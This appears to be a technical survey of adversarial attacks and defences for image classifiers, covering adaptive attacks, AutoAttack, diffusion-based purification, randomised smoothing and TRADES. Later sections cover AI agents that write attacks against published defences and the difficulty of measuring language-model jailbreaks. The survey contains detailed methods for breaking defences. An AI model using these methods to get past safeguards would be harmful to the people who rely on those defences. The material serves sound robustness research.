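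Researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved an image very slightly in a random direction and plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes. The curve consisted of nearly flat stretches separated by jumps. The gradient gives the slope of one stretch but contains no information about the jumps.

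A one-pixel example shows how the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 over each stretch of 0.1 brightness levels and then jumps up by 0.02. The gradient is −0.1 per level wherever it exists, so PGD darkens the pixel. But each stretch and the jump after it together raise the loss by 0.01, or 0.1 per level. An attacker who compares the loss four levels above the starting value with the loss four levels below it finds a difference of about 0.8 and correctly brightens the pixel.

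The successful attack used this kind of comparison to estimate the overall slope at each of 100 steps, from 20,000 random changes to the image with a standard deviation of 8/255. This takes about two million evaluations per image. (The paper's formula averages gradients, which would miss the jumps, but its text describes finite differences, so the gradient symbols are probably a misprint.) Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy above 40% at this budget, so adding k-WTA had removed most of its benefit.

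### A detector that adds noise

The defence in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) tries to recognise adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and watching the logits. Let g(x) be the logit of some other class minus the logit of the predicted class, which is always negative. The detector computes

average of g(x + noise) − g(x)

and rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any class. The inventors reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

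Tramèr's group found no obvious fault in the evaluation, so they looked at what makes the result large. The invented numbers below illustrate the two ways this can happen.

| Image | g(x) | Average g(x + noise) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | −8 | −7 | 1 |
| Example made with PGD | −40 | −20 | 20 |
| Example made with Carlini and Wagner's attack | −0.1 | 6 | 6.1 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps raising the loss, so the network becomes abnormally confident in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise pushes the image back across. The detector's inventors had also combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which makes an adversarial example withstand noise but still leaves the network too confident. To evade this detector, an adversarial example must be misclassified with the same confidence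 and resistance to noise as an ordinary image.

Tramèr's group achieved this by copying the logits of a clean image x_t from another class. They used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z gives the logits. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Averaging this new loss over random noise, as in EOT, reduced detection to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. EOT had failed for the inventors because they had applied it to the wrong loss.

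### Combining weak defences

Defences that fail individually might still force an attacker to make much larger changes when combined. Warren He and colleagues tested this in 2017 on three combinations, measuring the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each combination and its components.

They first tested Xu's feature squeezing detector, which combines rounding with median filtering. On MNIST, the change needed to fool the defence rose from 3.86 with rounding alone to 4.76 with the combination. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to fall from 0.945 to 0.601. But an example that gets past the detector must produce similar probabilities before and after rounding, so it will usually fool the rounded classifier too. The 0.945 was therefore probably too high because the search missed smaller changes that would have worked.

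Another defence used 21 networks for MNIST. One classified all ten digits, and each of the other twenty specialised in a subset of them, chosen according to which digits networks most often confuse under FGSM attack. The inventors expected that no attack could fool all the relevant networks at once. Warren He and colleagues added up the losses of every network that could recognise the target digit and obtained a unanimous wrong answer for every image. The average change to an image was 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. They call this increase slight, which understates it.

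Researchers combined three unrelated detectors for CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. One was a network trained to separate adversarial images from clean ones, another did the same using the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, and the third measured how unusual the last hidden layer's values were. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors required changing the image by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.11 for the undefended classifier.

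Transfer between detectors partly explains why combining them helped so little. Examples made to evade the inner-layer detector also evaded the third detector 92% of the time and the image-based one 51% of the time. Examples made against the third detector transferred less often, evading the other two 18% and 21% of the time. But an adaptive attacker does not need transfer, since one loss can include all the detectors. He et al. attacked at most 100 images per dataset and studied only weak components, so their results do not rule out a gain from adding a component to a defence that already works.

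### AutoAttack

Tailoring an attack takes expertise and time, and two testers may get different results for the same defence. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard test, AutoAttack, that runs without any tuning. It consists of four attacks:

| Attack | Method |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size |
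| APGD with the DLR loss | the same, aimed at each of nine wrong classes |
| FAB | searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and keeps those that help, using only the class scores |

A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can expose a defence that works only by hiding them.

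APGD starts with steps of twice the budget, which let it explore widely, and shortens them as it goes. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. For example, with a budget of 8/255, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 raise the loss, the attack returns to its best point and continues with steps of 8/255.

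**The loss.** Defensive distillation showed that oversized logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) to be immune to this:

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the DLR at −0.5, but it makes the probability of "cat" round to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. One CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16% with the DLR loss.

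Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the inventors had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its inventors had used 180 restarts in their own evaluation. The table shows how much the drop varied between models.

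| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Mądry's PGD training | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Wong's one-step training with random start | CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| k-WTA | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Largest drop among the main results | MNIST | 64.25% | 0.00% |

AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of adversarial training by a few points, while several defences that had been reported as stronger ended far below adversarial training. For models with random components, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step. It lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests of such models, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

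The mixture of attacks was also useful. On the models without random components, APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks. The others sometimes fell far behind, by as much as 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy.

### A fixed test or a tailored one

RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep that figure meaningful, Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the cleaning defences, including rounding, random cropping and Defense-GAN's 200-step search.

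A fixed test such as AutoAttack makes results comparable, because everyone who runs it on a model gets nearly the same number. It also prevents a defence's inventors from choosing a weak attack, even by accident. Tramèr's group object that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. Croce and Hein do not dispute this and recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

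The two sides tested some of the same defences. The results for k-WTA support Tramèr's group, because AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 18.50%, while the tailored attack reduced it to 0.16%. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%, almost exactly the 44.03% that Gowal's more computationally intensive attack had reached, which supports the fixed test. A standard suite therefore seems adequate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, which have usable gradients, but unreliable for designs that interfere with gradients. RobustBench's entry rules reflect the same distinction.

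The leaderboard also takes tailored attacks into account. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how it lists each model's best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. The paper proposes a compromise in which a program chooses the combination of attacks instead of using four fixed ones. The program selects only from existing attacks, so it cannot create one for a new kind of defence.

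### A claim, a refutation and a correction

AutoAttack can give misleading results outside the range where it works well, as one recent defence shows. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

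The network receives four copies of each image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, all with random noise, shifts and colour changes. It makes a separate prediction from each of several layers, because an attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores, and finally takes the median or a similar middle value for each class.

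Suppose three layers give "dog" and "cat" the scores (5, 2), (4, 2) and (0, 20). The averages are 3 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", so averaging would give the answer "cat" because of one fooled layer. The first subtraction gives (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second changes nothing. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so CrossMax answers "dog".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also saw that attacks on their network produced recognisable features of the target class, and took this as a sign of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, agreed that many robust networks have this property but pointed out that fragile ones can have it too. To test the original evaluation, they retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The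 original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the claims of robustness.

The defence was trained with its published code and attacked on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each row from PGD to the fourth attack adds a change to the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
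| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a margin loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax while computing the attack made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, because CrossMax had been masking the gradients. Every technique in the table was already well known.

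The first version of this refutation contained a serious error. The attack had several stages, and each limited the change relative to the previous stage's result instead of the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some changes had reached 160/255, twenty times the permitted size, and argued that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stayed within the limit. The table gives the corrected results. An accuracy of 11% is higher than an ordinary network's under the same attack, so Fort was right in a narrow sense, but most of the claimed robustness was gone. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions behind the 72% and 78% claims because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

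Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program that has access only to the original images and the defence. This check would have caught the error, and it works for any attack because a successful adversarial example is easy to verify.

### AI agents that write attacks

Because attacks on defences are easy to verify, they are also a good task for AI agents, programs in which a language model writes code, runs it and revises it based on the results. If an agent can read an unfamiliar defence and devise a suitable attack, it could automate testing without relying on one fixed strategy. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. The agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

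The agent had to run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and then extend the attack to many steps. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 published defences, respectively. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never tried an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that the version did not contain.

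Other failures involved the attack itself. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient unrelated to the defence. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agent never worked out how to repair them, the skill that Tramèr's group considered essential. Giving the agent the published attack on a defence did not help much.

The results improved within months. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the course versions. A group of agents broke 37% and 87%, respectively. These models are now well behind the best available, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. In 2026, white-box attacks designed by agents outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models, but that result does not show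 how well agents would do against image defences.

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore too strong, at least for the defences that agents have broken. Tramèr's group were right that an attack has to be tailored to its defence, but an agent can sometimes do this instead of a person. An agent's failure is still weak evidence of robustness, since the agent may only have been unable to get old code to run.

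### When success is hard to define

All these tests depend on the precise question of whether any change of at most 8/255 makes the classifier wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks has moved to problems without such a question, where progress is harder to measure. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a language model produce harmful text despite its safeguards. People disagree about what counts as harmful, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output, and that model can also be wrong or vulnerable to attack.

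Jailbreaks of language models have no natural limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Altering a picture of a cat until it shows a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, but any prompt that makes a language model produce harmful text is a failure. Gradients are much less useful for text than for pixels because text consists of separate symbols. Rando and colleagues report that people still find worse failures than automated searches do. Many leading models are available only through online services whose owners change them without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat a test on the same system.

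Rando and colleagues discuss several objections, including that working on real threats may be worth the loss of precision and that newer language models seem harder to attack than older ones. They reply to the second that it shows progress against typical attacks but not against the worst ones, a distinction that many inventors of image defences missed. For scientific work they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, such as robustness within an ℓp budget, even though that problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

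## Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN cleaned images with generative models that researchers soon replaced with better ones. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 was 70.64%, higher than that of any comparable adversarially trained network at the time. Attacks with better gradients have since reduced this to about 42%. A related method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that its answer is robust, though only to much smaller changes.

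### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is trained on images with known amounts of added noise. If x₀ is a clean image and z is a list of independent standard normal numbers, the noisy image at time t is

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · z

Here āₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises from 1 to 1,000, so the picture gradually disappears into the noise. A network learns to estimate z from xₜ and t. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise after each step.

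DiffPure starts partway through this process:

1. Add noise to the received image up to a chosen time t*.
2. Run the denoising steps from t* back to 0.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

For CIFAR-10, t* is typically 100. Diffusion models scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. With the usual noise schedule, step 1 multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest change the attacker can make to any value. This noise alone does not hide the attack, because over 3,072 values the attacker's changes can add up to a length of 3.3, while the noise typically has a component of only 0.32 in that direction. Removing the attack therefore depends mostly on the denoising steps.

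Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow closer as t* increases, which favours a large t*. But too much noise erases the subject of the picture, and the diffusion model may then produce a convincing picture of something else. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Divide and Conquer* that no single noise level can both remove the attack and preserve the content. Their purifier adds more noise where the classifier's attention is concentrated and less elsewhere.

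On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure had a reported accuracy of 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for real-time use and did not protect against changes in colour.

### Getting a gradient through the purifier

An attacker with full access has to differentiate through every denoising step, each of which is a pass through a large network. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) blame the failure of earlier attacks on vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so a long chain of steps can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

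Nie's group avoided this with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and finds the gradient by solving a second equation. The method uses little memory and is exact in theory, but *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that it depends on a numerical solver whose errors make it unsuitable for measuring robustness.

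Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed the attacker's gradient through a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker might replace 100 denoising steps with 20 and backpropagate through those. This gradient is for a slightly different purifier, but it was more useful to the attacker than the adjoint gradient.

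Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, removed the approximation with checkpointing. Their attack runs the full purifier and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

∂loss/∂xₜ = ∂loss/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

The graphics card needs to hold only one step's calculations in memory at a time. Recomputing each step roughly doubles the running time. The gradients match those of ordinary backpropagation to about six decimal places.

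Randomness affects both the attack and the measured accuracy. Du and colleagues average gradients over 20 purifications at each attack step (expectation over transformation, or EOT), then save the altered images and classify each one after 50 new purifications. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, but only from 55% to 58% with 50.

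They also re-scored DiffAttack in this way, and DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% with 50 fresh purifications per image, compared with the reported 46.88%. Counting an attack as successful the first time a random purification leads to a wrong answer overstates its strength. That rule would suit a threat model in which the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one error.

### How the reported robustness fell

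The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All the results use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, except that *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) appears to use a larger one.

| Evaluation | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.06% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
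| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | DiffAttack, original scoring | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | their own adaptive attack | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | APGD with EOT, exact gradients | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 41.76% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came in 2023. Using surrogate gradients reduced accuracy by about 8 points, and replacing AutoAttack with a long PGD attack reduced it by another 16. AutoAttack, even in its version for randomised models, is therefore a poor test of this defence.

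Exact gradients strengthened the attacks less than the last two rows suggest. When each image was purified only once, as in the earlier tests, Du's two attacks left accuracies of 45.69% and 43.53%. Both are close to Lee and Kim's 46.84%, given a sampling error of about four points for Du's 510 images.

On ImageNet, the same attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy with ResNet-50 from the reported 40.93% to 22%, though on only 100 images. It did the most damage to an older purifier built on an energy-based model, which cleans an image by taking 1,500 small, noisy steps towards more probable images. Its reported accuracy was 54.90% under BPDA with EOT, but it fell to 6.08% under exact gradients. Du and colleagues had replaced the model's activation functions with smoother ones, but this version still had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, so the change explains little of the fall.

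### Compression and luck

Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification moved attacked images further from the originals, whereas Nie's group had described it as recovering the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance from the originals rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. A measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

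This helps to explain why BPDA, which assumes that purification barely changes the image, works so badly against diffusion purification. In Du's tests, DiffPure was still 86% accurate under BPDA.

Liu and Wei then separated the effect of the input from that of the purifier's random noise. They purified many slightly different versions of one image. The average distance from the centre of the group grew from 1.00 to 3.28 when they used new noise for each version, but shrank to 0.24 when they used the same noise for all of them. The purifier therefore pulls similar images together, but towards a point that depends heavily on the noise.

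An attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor the attack to it. When Liu and Wei used the same noise for the attack and the test, accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. When they averaged the attack over random noise and the attacker did not know the test noise, accuracy fell only to 59.3%.

They attribute the 23.7% to compression, the shrinking of differences between nearby images. The table shows how compression and accuracy with known noise change with t*. The last column is the budget of eight brightness levels multiplied by the share of the distance that remains, which roughly estimates how much of the attack reaches the classifier.

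| t* | Share of distance remaining | Accuracy, noise known | Effective budget, brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% | 3.4 |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 1.8 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 1.6 |

Liu and Wei also measured how large a change the undefended classifier could withstand on each image. Combining this with the compression at t* = 100, they predicted an accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For a variant that skips the noise-adding step, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. The predictions were probably too high partly because Liu and Wei measured compression with random changes, while an attacker can look for changes that shrink less. Their analysis suggests looking among changes from one natural-looking image to another, which denoising largely preserves, while it strongly reduces changes that make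 an image look unnatural.

Liu and Wei count only the accuracy with known noise as genuine robustness and call the rest gradient masking. This standard is too strict for a defender who draws new secret noise for every image, since the attacker cannot then aim at one known outcome. Du's results also cast doubt on their conclusion that EOT cannot remove the masking. Against a similar diffusion model, Du's attack with 20 purifications per step left 40.20% accuracy when each image was purified once, far below the 59.3% that Liu and Wei measured with EOT. The two defences may differ in detail, but much of the apparent protection from randomness seems to have come from a weak attack.

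### More noise, and more realistic pictures

Defenders have continued to improve these purifiers. Lee and Kim proposed running the purifier several times with increasing amounts of noise, and reported 55.82% accuracy under PGD with EOT. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add far more noise than DiffPure and use the received image to guide the denoising. They choose a random point near that image and mix each of the model's early denoising steps with a step towards it. The point must be close enough to preserve the subject but far enough away not to restore the attack. The guidance must also stop before denoising ends. When it didn't, accuracy under attack was close to zero because the purifier reconstructed the attacker's changes.

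NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. They tested it with 200 steps of PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA, all with EOT. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those they list for an adversarially trained network of the same size.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% |
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% |

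An attacker can choose the stronger attack for each defence, which leaves NADD at 59.52% accuracy and the adversarially trained network at 63.38%. Nguyen and colleagues claim that NADD beats adversarial training, but they base this on the AutoAttack results. On ImageNet they report a record 44.23%, but only under AutoAttack, which was the weaker of the two attacks on CIFAR-10. NADD has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 1 second per ImageNet picture, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier.

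They state that NADD does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but also conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". They did not design an attack around the guidance step, leaving that to future work.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied a faster kind of purifier, which compresses an image with a neural network and then reconstructs it. Some compression models are designed only to stay close to the original and tend to produce blurry pictures. Others fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to make the result look like a real photograph. Räber and colleagues call this property realism, and they compared low and high settings of it within the same model, CRDR.

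They attacked these purifiers on ImageNet with PGD using the true gradients, and with two forms of BPDA, one using the identity function and the other a network trained to imitate the purifier. They also tried distorting the reconstruction directly and using gradients from a different realism setting. The tests showed that one purifier, Hyperprior, clearly masked gradients. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 78.84% under PGD but 0.98% when the attacker used the imitation network.

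CRDR with high realism held up better, and its true gradients gave the attacker nearly the best results. But most of the tests used only ten PGD steps. Räber and colleagues also ran longer attacks on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

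The longer attack almost halved the accuracy of the realistic version. Realism still helped, even allowing for the difference in clean accuracy. About 31% of the images that the realistic version classified correctly survived 400 steps of the attack, compared with 17% for the other version. The purifier is deterministic, so secret random noise cannot explain the result. However, adding the purifier to 11 leading adversarially trained networks made every one of them less accurate under attack.

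### An attack that had not finished

Running an attack for long enough matters just as much outside the standard datasets. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses one of five products on a web-shop page of 960 × 540 pixels. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255. The changes were visible, but people could still recognise the products.

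Against attackers who did not know about the purifier, a four-step version of Pei's method kept 87.5% accuracy, and plain diffusion with one fixed noise level kept 85.0%. When attackers optimised through the purifier for 60 steps, these figures fell to 57.5% and 50.8%.

Lin and colleagues then extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart, on 20 pages where the shorter attack had rarely succeeded. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the 60-step attack had not converged. Accuracy with Pei's method fell less, from 97.5% to 95.0%. In a separate check of Pei's method on ten pages, accuracy did not fall when the perturbation budget rose from 8/255 to 24/255. Ten pages is a very small sample, but an attack that does not improve with a larger budget is one of the warning signs of masked gradients. Lin and colleagues describe their results under this attack as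 upper bounds.

Their tests against unaware attackers also show a trade-off in choosing the amount of noise. Raising a fixed noise level from 0.1 to 0.3 of the full range increased accuracy on attacked pages from 51.7% to 88.3%. At 0.4 it fell to 81.7%, and accuracy on unaltered pages was 15.5 points lower than without a purifier. Adding extra noise where the model's attention is concentrated, as Pei proposed, brought no clear benefit on these pages.

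### A vote with a proof

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the correct class wins with a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer:

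R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is 0.64.

The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the altered version. The attacker's change moves the cloud without changing its shape. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates the correct class from the rest, and the probability of the correct class becomes

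Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.61, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to one half. The argument requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it holds even for one with useless gradients.

The defender must estimate p by sampling, which leaves a small chance of error and limits the radius. If all of 10,000 noisy copies are classified correctly, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify, much like a larger t* in DiffPure.

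Cohen's group trained their classifier on noisy images because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. Denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and applies the same proof to the combination. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser, with a single denoising step for each noisy copy. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen's group.

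The certified changes are much smaller than those in the DiffPure tests. On a 256 × 256 colour image, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of about 7, which is 14 times the certified length. The proof also applies to DiffPure if the classifier's output is decided by a vote over many DiffPure runs, because DiffPure's first step adds Gaussian noise. At t* = 100, this noise is equivalent to a σ of about 0.17 on the usual 0–1 scale. With 10,000 runs per image, the largest radius DiffPure could certify is about 0.54, but covering every ℓ∞ change within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a radius of 1.74.

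## What has raised the robustness of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training adds computation only during training, so the network needs no purifier or repeated voting when it classifies an image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, has risen from 44.04% for Mądry's network to 73.71% for one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024.

The table shows the main steps. The figures for 2020 to 2023 come from a comparison in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), and the 2026 figure comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

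| Year | Main change | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry's PGD training | 44.04% | |
| 2020 | Early stopping | 53.42% | 9.4 |
| 2020 | Larger network, weight averaging | 57.14% | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 66.11% | 9.0 |
| 2023 | A better image generator | 70.69% | 4.6 |
| 2024 | More computation, better divided between network and data | 73.71% | 3.0 |
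| 2026 | Alignment with a diffusion model's features | 72.03% | 0.7 over the same network without it |

Nearly half of the 30-point gain up to 2024 came from training on generated images and from better image generators. This share is approximate because the networks also differ in size, training time and smaller details.

### TRADES

In 2019 the most prominent improvement was a new loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

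robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that the attacker's allowed changes could move across a decision boundary. Mądry's wide network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of attacked ones, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

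PGD training uses a single loss, computed on the altered image, for both kinds of error. The method of Zhang and colleagues, TRADES, gives each its own term:

loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such list is from another:

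KL(p ‖ q) = p₁·ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂·ln(p₂/q₂) + … + pₘ·ln(pₘ/qₘ)

The KL divergence is zero when the lists are identical. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and, in their experiments, compared the two outputs using cross-entropy, but researchers now usually use β and the KL divergence.

Suppose the network gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and an attack swaps those of "cat" and "dog". The KL divergence is then about 0.42. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.42, or about 2.9, and most of it comes from the change in the prediction. The second term does not use the correct label, so it can be computed for unlabelled images, and it moves the decision boundary away from the image even if the network's answer is wrong.

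A larger β puts more weight on boundary error. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising β to 5 increased accuracy under PGD by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five.

During training, TRADES adds very slight random noise to the image before starting the attack. Without the noise, the two outputs would be the same, so their difference would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero.

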